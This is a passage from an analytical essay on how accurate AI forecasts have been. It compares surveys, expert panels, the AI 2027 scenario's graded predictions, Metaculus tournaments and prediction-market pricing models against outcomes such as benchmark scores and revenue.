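Survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. On the five AI benchmarks, the early group had a mean score of −0.014 and the later group had +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. Two equally accurate groups would have mean scores at least this far apart about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

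The later group could have had a modest advantage, but a large difference in either direction is unlikely. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.085 for the gap, so the plausible range runs from a lead of about 0.09 for the early group to a lead of about 0.24 for the later group. With nearly 400 respondents split about equally between the groups, a lead of 0.24 is roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

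The outcomes help explain why the groups scored so similarly. Two of the five medians were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. Forecasters who predicted higher values would have done better on Cybench and OSWorld but worse on SWE-bench Verified. A timeline also depends on how much the forecaster thinks benchmarks matter. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil. Their timelines differ greatly, partly because Erdil considers benchmarks a less meaningful measure of progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

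The main weakness of this comparison is that hardly any sceptics took part. Half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and another 40% expected it between then and 2040, so about four fifths of the "later" group still had short timelines by most people's standards. The survey shows that expecting it several years earlier or later made little difference to accuracy among people who follow AI closely, but not how someone who expects AGI in 2100, or never, would have scored.

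The organisers' choice of questions also reflected one view of AI. About half the questions concerned benchmarks related to automated AI research, which is central to the *AI 2027* scenario. The AI Futures Project, which published that scenario, collaborated on the analysis. Forecasters who expected AI to struggle with messy physical or office work had few chances to earn points for that view.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

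*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) represents the short-timeline view more fully than any survey respondent does. Published in April 2025, it describes month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence and includes many figures that anyone can check.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that reality had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so that a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. In July 2026 they added a note that newer data put the pace closer to 75%, or 16 months. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace, such as the arrival of impressive but unreliable AI agents.

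Here too, some predictions were too high and others too low. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation rose more slowly than predicted.

The overall figure depends on several choices by the people being graded. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first. Averaging individual predictions would have given a more favorable 75%, or 84% using the median, but they considered that a worse measure. For METR's time horizons, the pace was 104% of a central trajectory from their model, but 66% of the trajectory they originally published, which contained an error.

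In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. By then they had dropped older predictions from the evaluation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. There is a case for using current data, but dropping the older predictions also removed the poor SWE-bench result, so we can't attribute the whole rise from 65% to faster progress.

One category may have been graded too harshly. After METR published a study of AI's effect on programmers, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. This made later progress look further behind the forecast, although part of the error was in the starting estimate. In a reply to a reader, the project called the resulting grade arguably unfair.

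The authors say that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later, which is normal for a distribution with a long tail of late dates. Reality should then usually turn out slower than a scenario built around the most likely year, so progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace doesn't make them overconfident to that degree. Nobody can calculate the scenario's calibration, because its individual predictions have no probabilities attached. The grading does show that a group with a very strong public commitment to short timelines described the direction of AI progress in 2025 well and mostly overestimated its speed.

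By November 2026, the same team had been surprised in the other direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discuss METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, a level the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model-based forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4%.

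A forecast of 4% for something that happens has a log score of −3.2, close to the superforecasters' −3.8 for the Olympiad. The question behind this 4% forecast didn't properly resolve, because METR would not have been surprised by a true overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. But the example suggests that short timelines don't prove a bias towards overestimating AI, since people can expect AGI within a few years and still be too conservative about the next three months.

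The team's beliefs also changed a lot. In August, Lifland's median date for an automated coder (AI good enough to replace a company's human software engineers) was January 2030. In November, all the authors thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. We wouldn't expect such a change from people whose priors are too strong for evidence to move them, whether or not the update was the right size.

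### Intervals that can't all be right

Overconfidence is sometimes detectable before any outcome is known. In late 2024, the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini invited readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) to forecast the answers to 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, partly because people forget how confident they once were. For most questions, readers gave an interval that they were 90% sure would contain the truth.

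Carlini (2025) found that the intervals were too narrow to be consistent with one another. In one question, respondents estimated the share of human competitors that the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. Whatever the result, at most half of their intervals could contain it, when about 90% should. They could answer "0% to 100%", but few gave intervals nearly that wide. Carlini reports the same overconfidence on every question, among both those who expect AGI soon and those who dismiss language models as a fad.

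The test works because intervals that don't overlap can't all contain the answer. Suppose half the respondents give a 90% interval of 20% to 60% and the other half give 80% to 99%. At least half of these intervals will miss, but we can't tell which ones until we know the answer. If it is 95%, the second camp was right, and because AI questions are correlated, that camp might be right on most of the 30 questions. So the narrow intervals show that the respondents as a group were overconfident, but we would need more evidence to show that both camps were.

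A few of Carlini's respondents said that the best system in 2027 would do worse than half of human competitors, although OpenAI's o1 could probably already do better than that. Many also gave price ranges for using a language model that excluded $1 per million tokens (small chunks of text), roughly what the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 already cost. By contrast, few respondents to one question allowed for the very low figure that would result if AI failed to take off and people used language models less.

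On some questions, the camp that thought something dramatic could happen was more uncertain than the other. People who thought that training a model might cost tens of billions of dollars tended to give much wider intervals than those who were confident it would stay below a billion. Likewise, nearly everyone who allowed for an AI disaster causing a million deaths or a trillion dollars of damage also allowed for no deaths or damage.

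The AI Digest forecasters did much better than Carlini's readers. Across their seven questions, about 77% of valid 80% intervals (702 of 906) contained the outcome. Coverage was about 81% on the five benchmarks but only 65% on revenue and public concern. The AI Digest forecasters predicted about one year ahead and were given current figures, while Carlini's readers predicted two to five years ahead, and many of their questions had no obvious trend to extend. Confident believers in early AGI can apparently be well calibrated on questions with good data and a near deadline. However, most AI Digest respondents gave no interval, and those who did may have been the more careful forecasters.

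Both groups were also self-selected. Carlini's respondents read a researcher's website, and AI Digest's followed its newsletter or saw its posts. People who think AI isn't worth following were unlikely to answer either survey, and their forecasts might be better or worse than those of the sceptics who did.

### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively on superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the domain experts' was 9%. The scores will depend heavily on which way it goes:

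| Result | Superforecasters' log score | Domain experts' log score | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI | −4.6 | −2.4 | 9 to 1 for the experts |
| Bostrom doesn't | −0.01 | −0.09 | 1.09 to 1 for the superforecasters |

A "yes" would be strong evidence for the experts' forecast over the superforecasters', but a "no" would be almost no evidence for either. The expert figure comes from five people, and the answer depends on one person's judgement of what counts as AGI.

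A second question, with more concrete criteria, is when a single AI system will be publicly known to pass a two-hour Turing test against skilled questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, and the nine AI experts' was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100. A date of 2029 or 2030 would fall inside the experts' interval but outside the superforecasters', and an earlier date would fall outside both.

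Other questions cover labour force participation in wealthy countries, US spending on computer research and development, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. These may be more useful than further questions about benchmarks, because the two groups disagreed more about how much AI would change the economy than about what it would be able to do. Questions on green hydrogen, carbon capture, and solar and wind power will also show whether experts still expect too much of climate technology.

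The institute plans to compare participants' accuracy over these five to eight years with their views on long-term risk. That should be a fairer test than the one in 2025, because the later questions cover a longer period, over which forecasts of faster and slower AI progress diverge more.

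## Repeated surveys of experts

The 2022 and 2023 projects followed people for a few months and attracted only those willing to argue for that long. Surveys reach many more experts, which makes it easier to compare views across professions. Repeating a survey also shows whether views change as AI develops.

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, asked machine-learning researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time inviting those who had published at leading AI venues. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly. If a new sample of researchers predicts an earlier date for AGI, researchers may have changed their minds, or different researchers may have replied. Using a panel rules out the second explanation, as long as its members keep answering.

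### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

The 2023 survey is the largest of the four. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey team wrote to around 20,000 people, offered $50 each and got a response rate of 15%.

Each respondent received a randomly chosen version of the questions. Some forecast "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines better and cheaper than people at every task. Others forecast "full automation of labor", which AI Impacts defines as the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply. If machines can do every task, it should be possible to build machines for every occupation, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. But the first group gave high-level machine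 intelligence a 50% chance by 2047, while the second group's forecast for full automation didn't reach 50% until 2116.

Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap, because the occupations question is about what "could be built". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether researchers really expect people to leave machines that are better at everything largely unused for generations. He suspects respondents chose not to think very hard about it.

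Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But the groups were random samples of the same researchers, so the wording must have caused most of the difference between their answers. Averaging thousands of answers doesn't remove this kind of effect, because the wording pushes everyone who sees a given version in the same direction.

The way a survey asks for forecasts also affects the answers. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) gave some researchers fixed probabilities and asked for the matching years, and gave others fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The first method produced timelines 57% shorter than the second, which would reduce a 40-year wait to about 17 years.

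Analysts then fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves that always reach 100% eventually, although some researchers may think the milestone will never come. Their method gives 2058 for the 2016 survey, while the original analysis gave 2061, a small difference compared with the effect of wording.

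### How the dates moved

The table gives the year by which researchers, taken together, saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The 2019 row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used an easier target of machines that outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
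| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

*2022 AI expert survey results*, a preliminary report on the third of these, gave 2059 instead of 2060. Either way, the date barely changed for six years and then moved 13 years earlier in one year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, so a large update was reasonable. But AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, so some of the change may come from the new respondents.

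Zhang and colleagues also contacted all 352 respondents from 2016 and matched 49 people's answers across the two surveys. This group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the shift wasn't statistically significant.

The date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advances in language models may explain this. Researchers apparently took these advances into account when forecasting the most closely related task, but the advances seem to have had no effect on their forecast for high-level machine intelligence.

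The dates respondents gave depend too heavily on the question's wording to count as strong priors, even though they stayed stable across surveys. Many respondents may firmly believe that human-level AI is "some decades away" and produce a number to match when asked.

### A mathematics forecast that failed within two years

AI Impacts published the most recent survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The researchers had answered it in December 2024. Todd reports that the median researcher in that survey didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054.

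In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The experts' median forecast was about 28 years too late.

The wording of the task doesn't make the forecast more accurate. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* describes the 2023 version as solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem", and AI Impacts says it makes only minor edits to its task descriptions between surveys. A Millennium problem is therefore an example of what would count, not a requirement. The wording also doesn't mention prize money or journal publication, which could take years.

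In 2023 the researchers answered 27 years, or 2050. If the two figures are comparable, researchers became slightly more pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics shortly before that progress was fastest.

A median of 2054 still leaves some probability for 2026. If a researcher thinks the chance is the same every year, a 50% chance within 30 years implies about a 4% chance in the 21 months between the survey and the proof. Events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, and this example stands out partly because it was a surprise. AI Impacts asks about many other milestones, and a fair score would include all of them.

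Other groups did little better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked in 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem. The median expert gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. With a constant yearly chance, 20% by 2030 also implies only about 4% by September 2026. A quarter of the experts gave 10% or less by 2030, and another quarter gave 50% or more. If the panel's organisers count the Navier–Stokes proof, the second group gave the outcome at least five times the probability that the first group did.

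Many panellists with low forecasts had argued from a base rate, which was that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That was a sensible reference class for human mathematicians, but it provided little evidence about how AI would perform.

Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, despite being more optimistic about AI than most of the panel. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the result. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called it "pure fantasy".

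### A panel that answers every month

The panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* has a broader membership than the AI Impacts surveys. It has 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Each month, participants answer five or six questions and explain their answers in writing. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and all participants can win prizes for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. The organisers plan to continue for at least three years.

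In the first three waves, differences between the four kinds of expert, who included computer scientists and economists, were small and rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts that the organisers compared, and more in 21%. For 2030, the median expert forecast that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, and the median member of the public forecast 50%.

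The large disagreements were between individuals in the same profession. One expert thought the two and a half years since ChatGPT gave no reason to expect rapid progress over the next five years. Another, who had watched the same events, called the progress of the last three years immense and thought highly autonomous systems might follow.

To measure this disagreement, the organisers ask for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile on many questions and fit a distribution to each person's answers. The variance of all the distributions combined is then the sum of two parts:

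total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts.

Suppose half of a panel centres its forecasts on 10% and the other half on 30%, and everyone's forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Uncertainty within each person and disagreement between people then each contribute 100 to the variance. Across all questions of this type in the real panel, uncertainty within individuals accounts for 49% of the variation and disagreement between them for 51%.

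This split means that these experts express enough uncertainty to cover their disagreements with one another, but no extra for an error they all share. Suppose that forecasts follow bell curves and the two parts are equal. The range between a person's 25th and 75th percentiles should contain the outcome half the time. If the panel's average forecast is exactly right, half of the panel's ranges will contain the outcome. If the average is off by one standard deviation of a typical person's forecast, only about 33% will, and if it's off by two, about 9% will.

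### What nine months changed

In summer 2025, the panel forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question and compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who replied both times.

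| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 respondents, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

Three quarters of the participants hardly changed their view of where AI was heading, which at first seems like too small a change. The best FrontierMath score rose from 19% when the panel started to about 40% by the end of 2025, and AI exceeded the experts' forecasts on a difficult programming benchmark within weeks.

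However, nine months is only about 5% of the time between the first survey and the end of 2040. In the first wave, the average expert forecast had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3 levels. If news about 2040 arrives at a steady rate, a Bayesian's typical revision over those months should be about 0.3 levels, by the principle Augenblick and Rabin used in their test. The average changes of 0.20 and 0.39 are close to that.

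By the same calculation, many individuals moved too much. About a quarter changed by more than one level, which should almost never happen if typical revisions are 0.3 levels. So many large changes would make sense only if participants had resolved about half of their uncertainty about 2040 in those nine months. Most of these changes were probably noise. Participants had to spread their probabilities over several levels, and few probably remembered exactly what they had written the previous summer. Nearly as many people made large moves down as up, which noise would also produce.

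The news in those months was unusual, so the average forecast could reasonably have moved further. How much further depends on how much benchmark scores help predict what society will be like in 2040, and forecasters disagree about that too. Someone who had always expected AI to be capable and institutions to change slowly had little reason to revise their forecast because of a mathematics score.

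The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed roughly half of the gap between the two groups. On some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. For software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. If AGI comes this century, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had much later dates than AI experts. The questions and some of the people were different then, but it would be hard to argue now that superforecasters as a group have a fixed prior against fast AI progress.

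### How the panel's forecasts turned out

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its early forecasts with outcomes in October 2026. The table shows several of his comparisons and one from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
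|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most panellists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
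| Work done with AI assistance, end of 2025 | 4% (most panellists) | 5.7% |

All five forecasts were too low. On FrontierMath, AI passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 more than four years early. It also scored above 90%, which only 23% of the experts had expected by 2030.

The LiveCodeBench result is less dramatic than it looks because the hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's article pointed out. The winning model solved five, or 33%, a score the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030, but the previous leading models had already solved three between them. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps because the benchmark's problems change over time. On either figure, the forecast for 2026 was too low before the year began.

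The five misses are also correlated, since better models both raise benchmark scores and bring in customers. With a correlation of 0.5, they provide less evidence than two independent misses would.

Still, some forecasters who weren't sceptical about AI also underestimated its revenue. The *AI 2027* scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The AI Digest respondents, most of whom expected human-level AI within 15 years, also underestimated revenue. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, though he says it was within his range.

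Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster one continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Steady progress that takes a score from 2% to 4% later takes it from 10% to 20%, but he had expected about 10% to 12%. On the log-odds scale, the first two steps are nearly the same size (0.71 and 0.81), while the step from 10% to 12% is only 0.20.

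The second mistake is more an error of arithmetic than of belief, and someone with no firm views about AI could easily make it. The first is harder to classify, because hedging between two trends is reasonable when you don't know which will continue, but the forecasts will be too low if the faster one does.

Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there were none. This is evidence that panellists don't underestimate everything about AI. But it is little evidence about whose overall view is right, because someone who expects AGI in 2029 could also have predicted a normal economy in 2026. Forecasters who generally assume that things change slowly would also have been wrong about benchmarks and right about GDP.

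Later questions should separate the views better. The median expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The average expert also expected 23% of panellists to say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, but reworded the description after criticism in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

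### Who agrees to take part

Before large surveys existed, most AI forecasts came from people who volunteered them in articles, books and talks. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 such predictions in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like older predictions that had already failed. In Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, the critic Émile Torres cites a 2012 study with the same finding as a reason not to panic over expert polls.

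The 24-year forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey falls within Armstrong and Sotala's range. It may still be right, since people who keep predicting AI in 20 years will eventually be right if it arrives at all. But the match is a reason to ask whether respondents worked out a date or chose a number of years that felt comfortable. On the panel's short-range questions, at least, experts' forecasts no longer resemble the public's. The median expert forecast for FrontierMath was too low, but the public's was even lower.

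Self-selection can greatly affect survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk, with a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the median answer for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. The audience saw slightly different wording and answered more than two years later, but the roughly tenfold difference probably arose mainly because people who are worried about AI risk are more likely to attend events about it.

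Inviting everyone at a set of conferences to take a survey avoids the worst of this problem. But a reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened it. This could matter a lot, because only 15% responded. Half the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. If only a quarter of nonrespondents would have given 5% or more, the share among all invited researchers would be about 29%.

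AI Impacts has several replies to the concern that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known that the survey covered extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only 10.3% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" gave the same median of 5%, and these people are unlikely to have joined because they were worried about AI.

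That check doesn't cover people who stayed away because they think the subject is silly. In 2024, AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they declined. Only 12 out of tens of thousands did, and two of them mentioned fears about the consequences of such research. Some known gaps in the sample probably have the opposite effect, making the forecasts later and the risk estimates lower. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier and gave higher estimates of risk.

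The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks for much more time, and fewer of the people its organisers targeted have joined. Of about 4,000 people in the full sampling frame, 280 completed at least one of the first three surveys, or 7%. Among those drawn from industry it was 3.5%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* shows how two groups' shares changed between invitation and participation:

| | Invited | Responded | Responded, after reweighting |
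|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a leading AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |

People with ties to effective altruism, many of whom worry about AI risk, were twice as common among respondents as among those invited. Lab employees, who see new models first, were less than half as common among respondents as among those invited. The organisers weighted the answers to correct for this, and their main results hardly changed.

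Reweighting can correct only for traits that the organisers measured. Suppose 30% of experts expect fast progress, and 20% of them agree to join, compared with 10% of the other experts. Those who expect fast progress would then make up 46% of the panel. Reweighting by age, job and degree wouldn't change that share if the two groups were alike in those traits. Similarly, doubling the weight of the few lab employees who joined improves the estimate only if their views are similar to those of the colleagues who declined.

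People who stay on a panel may also differ from those who leave. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third. The institute could compare views nine months apart only for the 264 people still answering in the eighth wave. If the people who left after losing interest in AI, or patience with the questions, had changed their views least, the true change was smaller than the published figures.

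## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Forecasting platforms score their users, and people who bet badly on prediction markets lose money. If feedback and financial incentives can correct strong views about AI, the effect should be visible in forecasts from these platforms and markets.

### Metaculus's record on AI

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned an AI forecasting tournament from Metaculus, with prize money and 111 questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the 69 questions that had resolved clearly by June 2023, using the platform's combined forecast when each closed.

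Each forecast was a distribution over possible values, such as the top score on a benchmark. Prieto found the probability that each forecast gave to values at or below the true one, reversing the scale where lower numbers meant faster progress. A figure of 0.9 therefore means that the forecast gave a 90% probability to slower progress than actually occurred. For an unbiased and well-calibrated forecaster, these figures should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed spread and an even one, and how likely a gap at least that large would be by chance.

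Prieto found no overall bias, since chance could explain the gap between forecasts and outcomes. But with 69 questions, the test can detect only gaps of about 16 percentage points or more. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out, which seems to have happened here. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that.

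A general tendency to expect too much or too little of AI wouldn't produce this pattern. Some of the overestimates also have little to do with AI. Several computing questions concerned a list of top supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on when conferences fall.

The pattern has since partly reversed. The AI Digest forecasters were roughly right about most benchmarks in 2025 but greatly underestimated revenue. One of them wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue.

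Prieto's results contain a clearer sign of overconfidence. When a forecast was too optimistic, the true value fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, the true value would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

An earlier, smaller Metaculus tournament had a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts, many of whom presumably had firm views about AI. Prieto found no bias in either direction on its 34 resolved questions. If anything, the group was too cautious on yes-or-no questions. The best estimate is that events it gave a 70% chance happened about 85% of the time, but the data are barely consistent with good calibration.

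### Do its AI forecasts beat chance?

Prieto concluded that Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in the larger tournament. The log score used there compares a forecast with a flat distribution over the range of possible answers, and a forecast that does no better than that distribution scores zero. The tournament's average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero.

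Earlier in 2023, Metaculus had answered a similar criticism of its yes-or-no questions. A critic had found a Brier score of 0.237 on some of them, close to the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Metaculus replied that its community forecast scored 0.207 on all 64 resolved AI questions and its performance-weighted forecast scored 0.182.

Metaculus also pointed out that good forecasters get poor scores on hard questions. If an event really has a 40% chance, someone who says 40% can expect a Brier score of 0.24. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were correct, the community's score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

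The record is consistent with good calibration, but it may show little discrimination between questions that resolved "yes" and those that resolved "no". If 30% of the questions resolved "yes", forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, almost the same as the community.

Metaculus did better on its 88 resolved questions with numerical answers. The community forecast scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a flat distribution, on a measure that averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. The performance-weighted forecast did slightly worse, at 0.103. That forecast also pushes the crowd's forecast towards the extremes, which helps when a crowd is too cautious. A Metaculus researcher explained in the comments that the crowd was already overconfident on the worst-scoring AI questions, so the adjustment made those forecasts worse.

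### Questions that resolve early

Scoring AI forecasts before their deadlines can also mislead. If 100 questions each ask whether something will happen within ten years, and each event has a true probability of 20%, about four of the events will have happened after two years. Those questions will have resolved "yes", but none can have resolved "no" yet. A table of resolved questions would then show events with a 20% forecast happening every time, even though every forecast matched the true probability.

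*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures this effect on Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events of all kinds. Only 35 of the events had resolved early, with their deadlines still in the future. Including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

The effect could be much larger for AI, where many questions have distant deadlines and progress has been fast. It also weakens some of the evidence that forecasters have been too conservative. By September 2026, AI had passed the expert panel's median FrontierMath forecast for 2030, but a 2030 forecast that is too high can't be counted as a miss until 2030. Misses on questions about the end of 2025 don't have this problem, because that deadline has passed.

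Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasters' dates for AGI moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even under criteria that include robotics. The forecasters clearly revised their prior beliefs, though perhaps too late.

### How a price forms when traders disagree

In a prediction market, each "yes" contract has a "no" counterpart that pays out if the event doesn't happen, and the two prices add up to a dollar. The price settles where people want to buy equal numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts, and the market doesn't calculate a median or average of their forecasts.

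Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, works out what this implies for risk-neutral traders, who care only about their expected winnings and so put their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. Suppose 100 such traders have a dollar each. Thirty believers think an event has a 60% chance, and 70 sceptics think it has a 1% chance. At a price of 30 cents, the believers spend $30 on 100 "yes" contracts, and the sceptics spend $70 on 100 "no" contracts at 70 cents each. Because the numbers of contracts match, the market price settles at 30 cents, or 30%, although the average belief is only 18.7%.

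In Manski's model, the price equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. At a price of 30 cents, 30% of traders think the chance is above 30%, and the price would be the same whether they thought it was 35% or 95%. A 30-cent price could therefore come from a crowd that agrees on roughly 30%, or from two camps near 0% and 100%.

Manski proves that when the market price is π, traders' average belief can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π². At a price of 30 cents, the range is 9% to 51%. At one cent, it is 0.01% to 1.99%, which is narrow in percentage points, but the top is about 200 times the bottom. For a catastrophe, that is the difference between a negligible risk and a serious one. Learning from the price doesn't help if traders move only part of the way towards it, because each of them stays on the same side of it.

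Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that real traders rarely bet everything they have. In their main model, traders have log utility, so doubling their wealth is worth the same to them however rich they are. Someone with wealth y and belief q, facing a price π, buys the number of contracts x that maximizes

q ln(y + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) ln(y − xπ).

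Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)).

A negative x means betting on "no". Since every "yes" contract needs a matching "no", the x's must add up to zero across all traders. The denominator is the same for everyone, so the sum of y(q − π) must be zero, and therefore

π = Σyq / Σy.

The price is the average belief, weighted by wealth. With 100 equally rich traders, the example above now gives 18.7 cents. Here is how the price changes if one camp has more money, with everyone's beliefs held fixed:

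| Wealth | Price with risk-neutral traders | Price with log-utility traders |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally rich | 30% | 19% |
| Each believer twice as rich as each sceptic | 46% | 28% |
| Each sceptic twice as rich as each believer | 18% | 11% |

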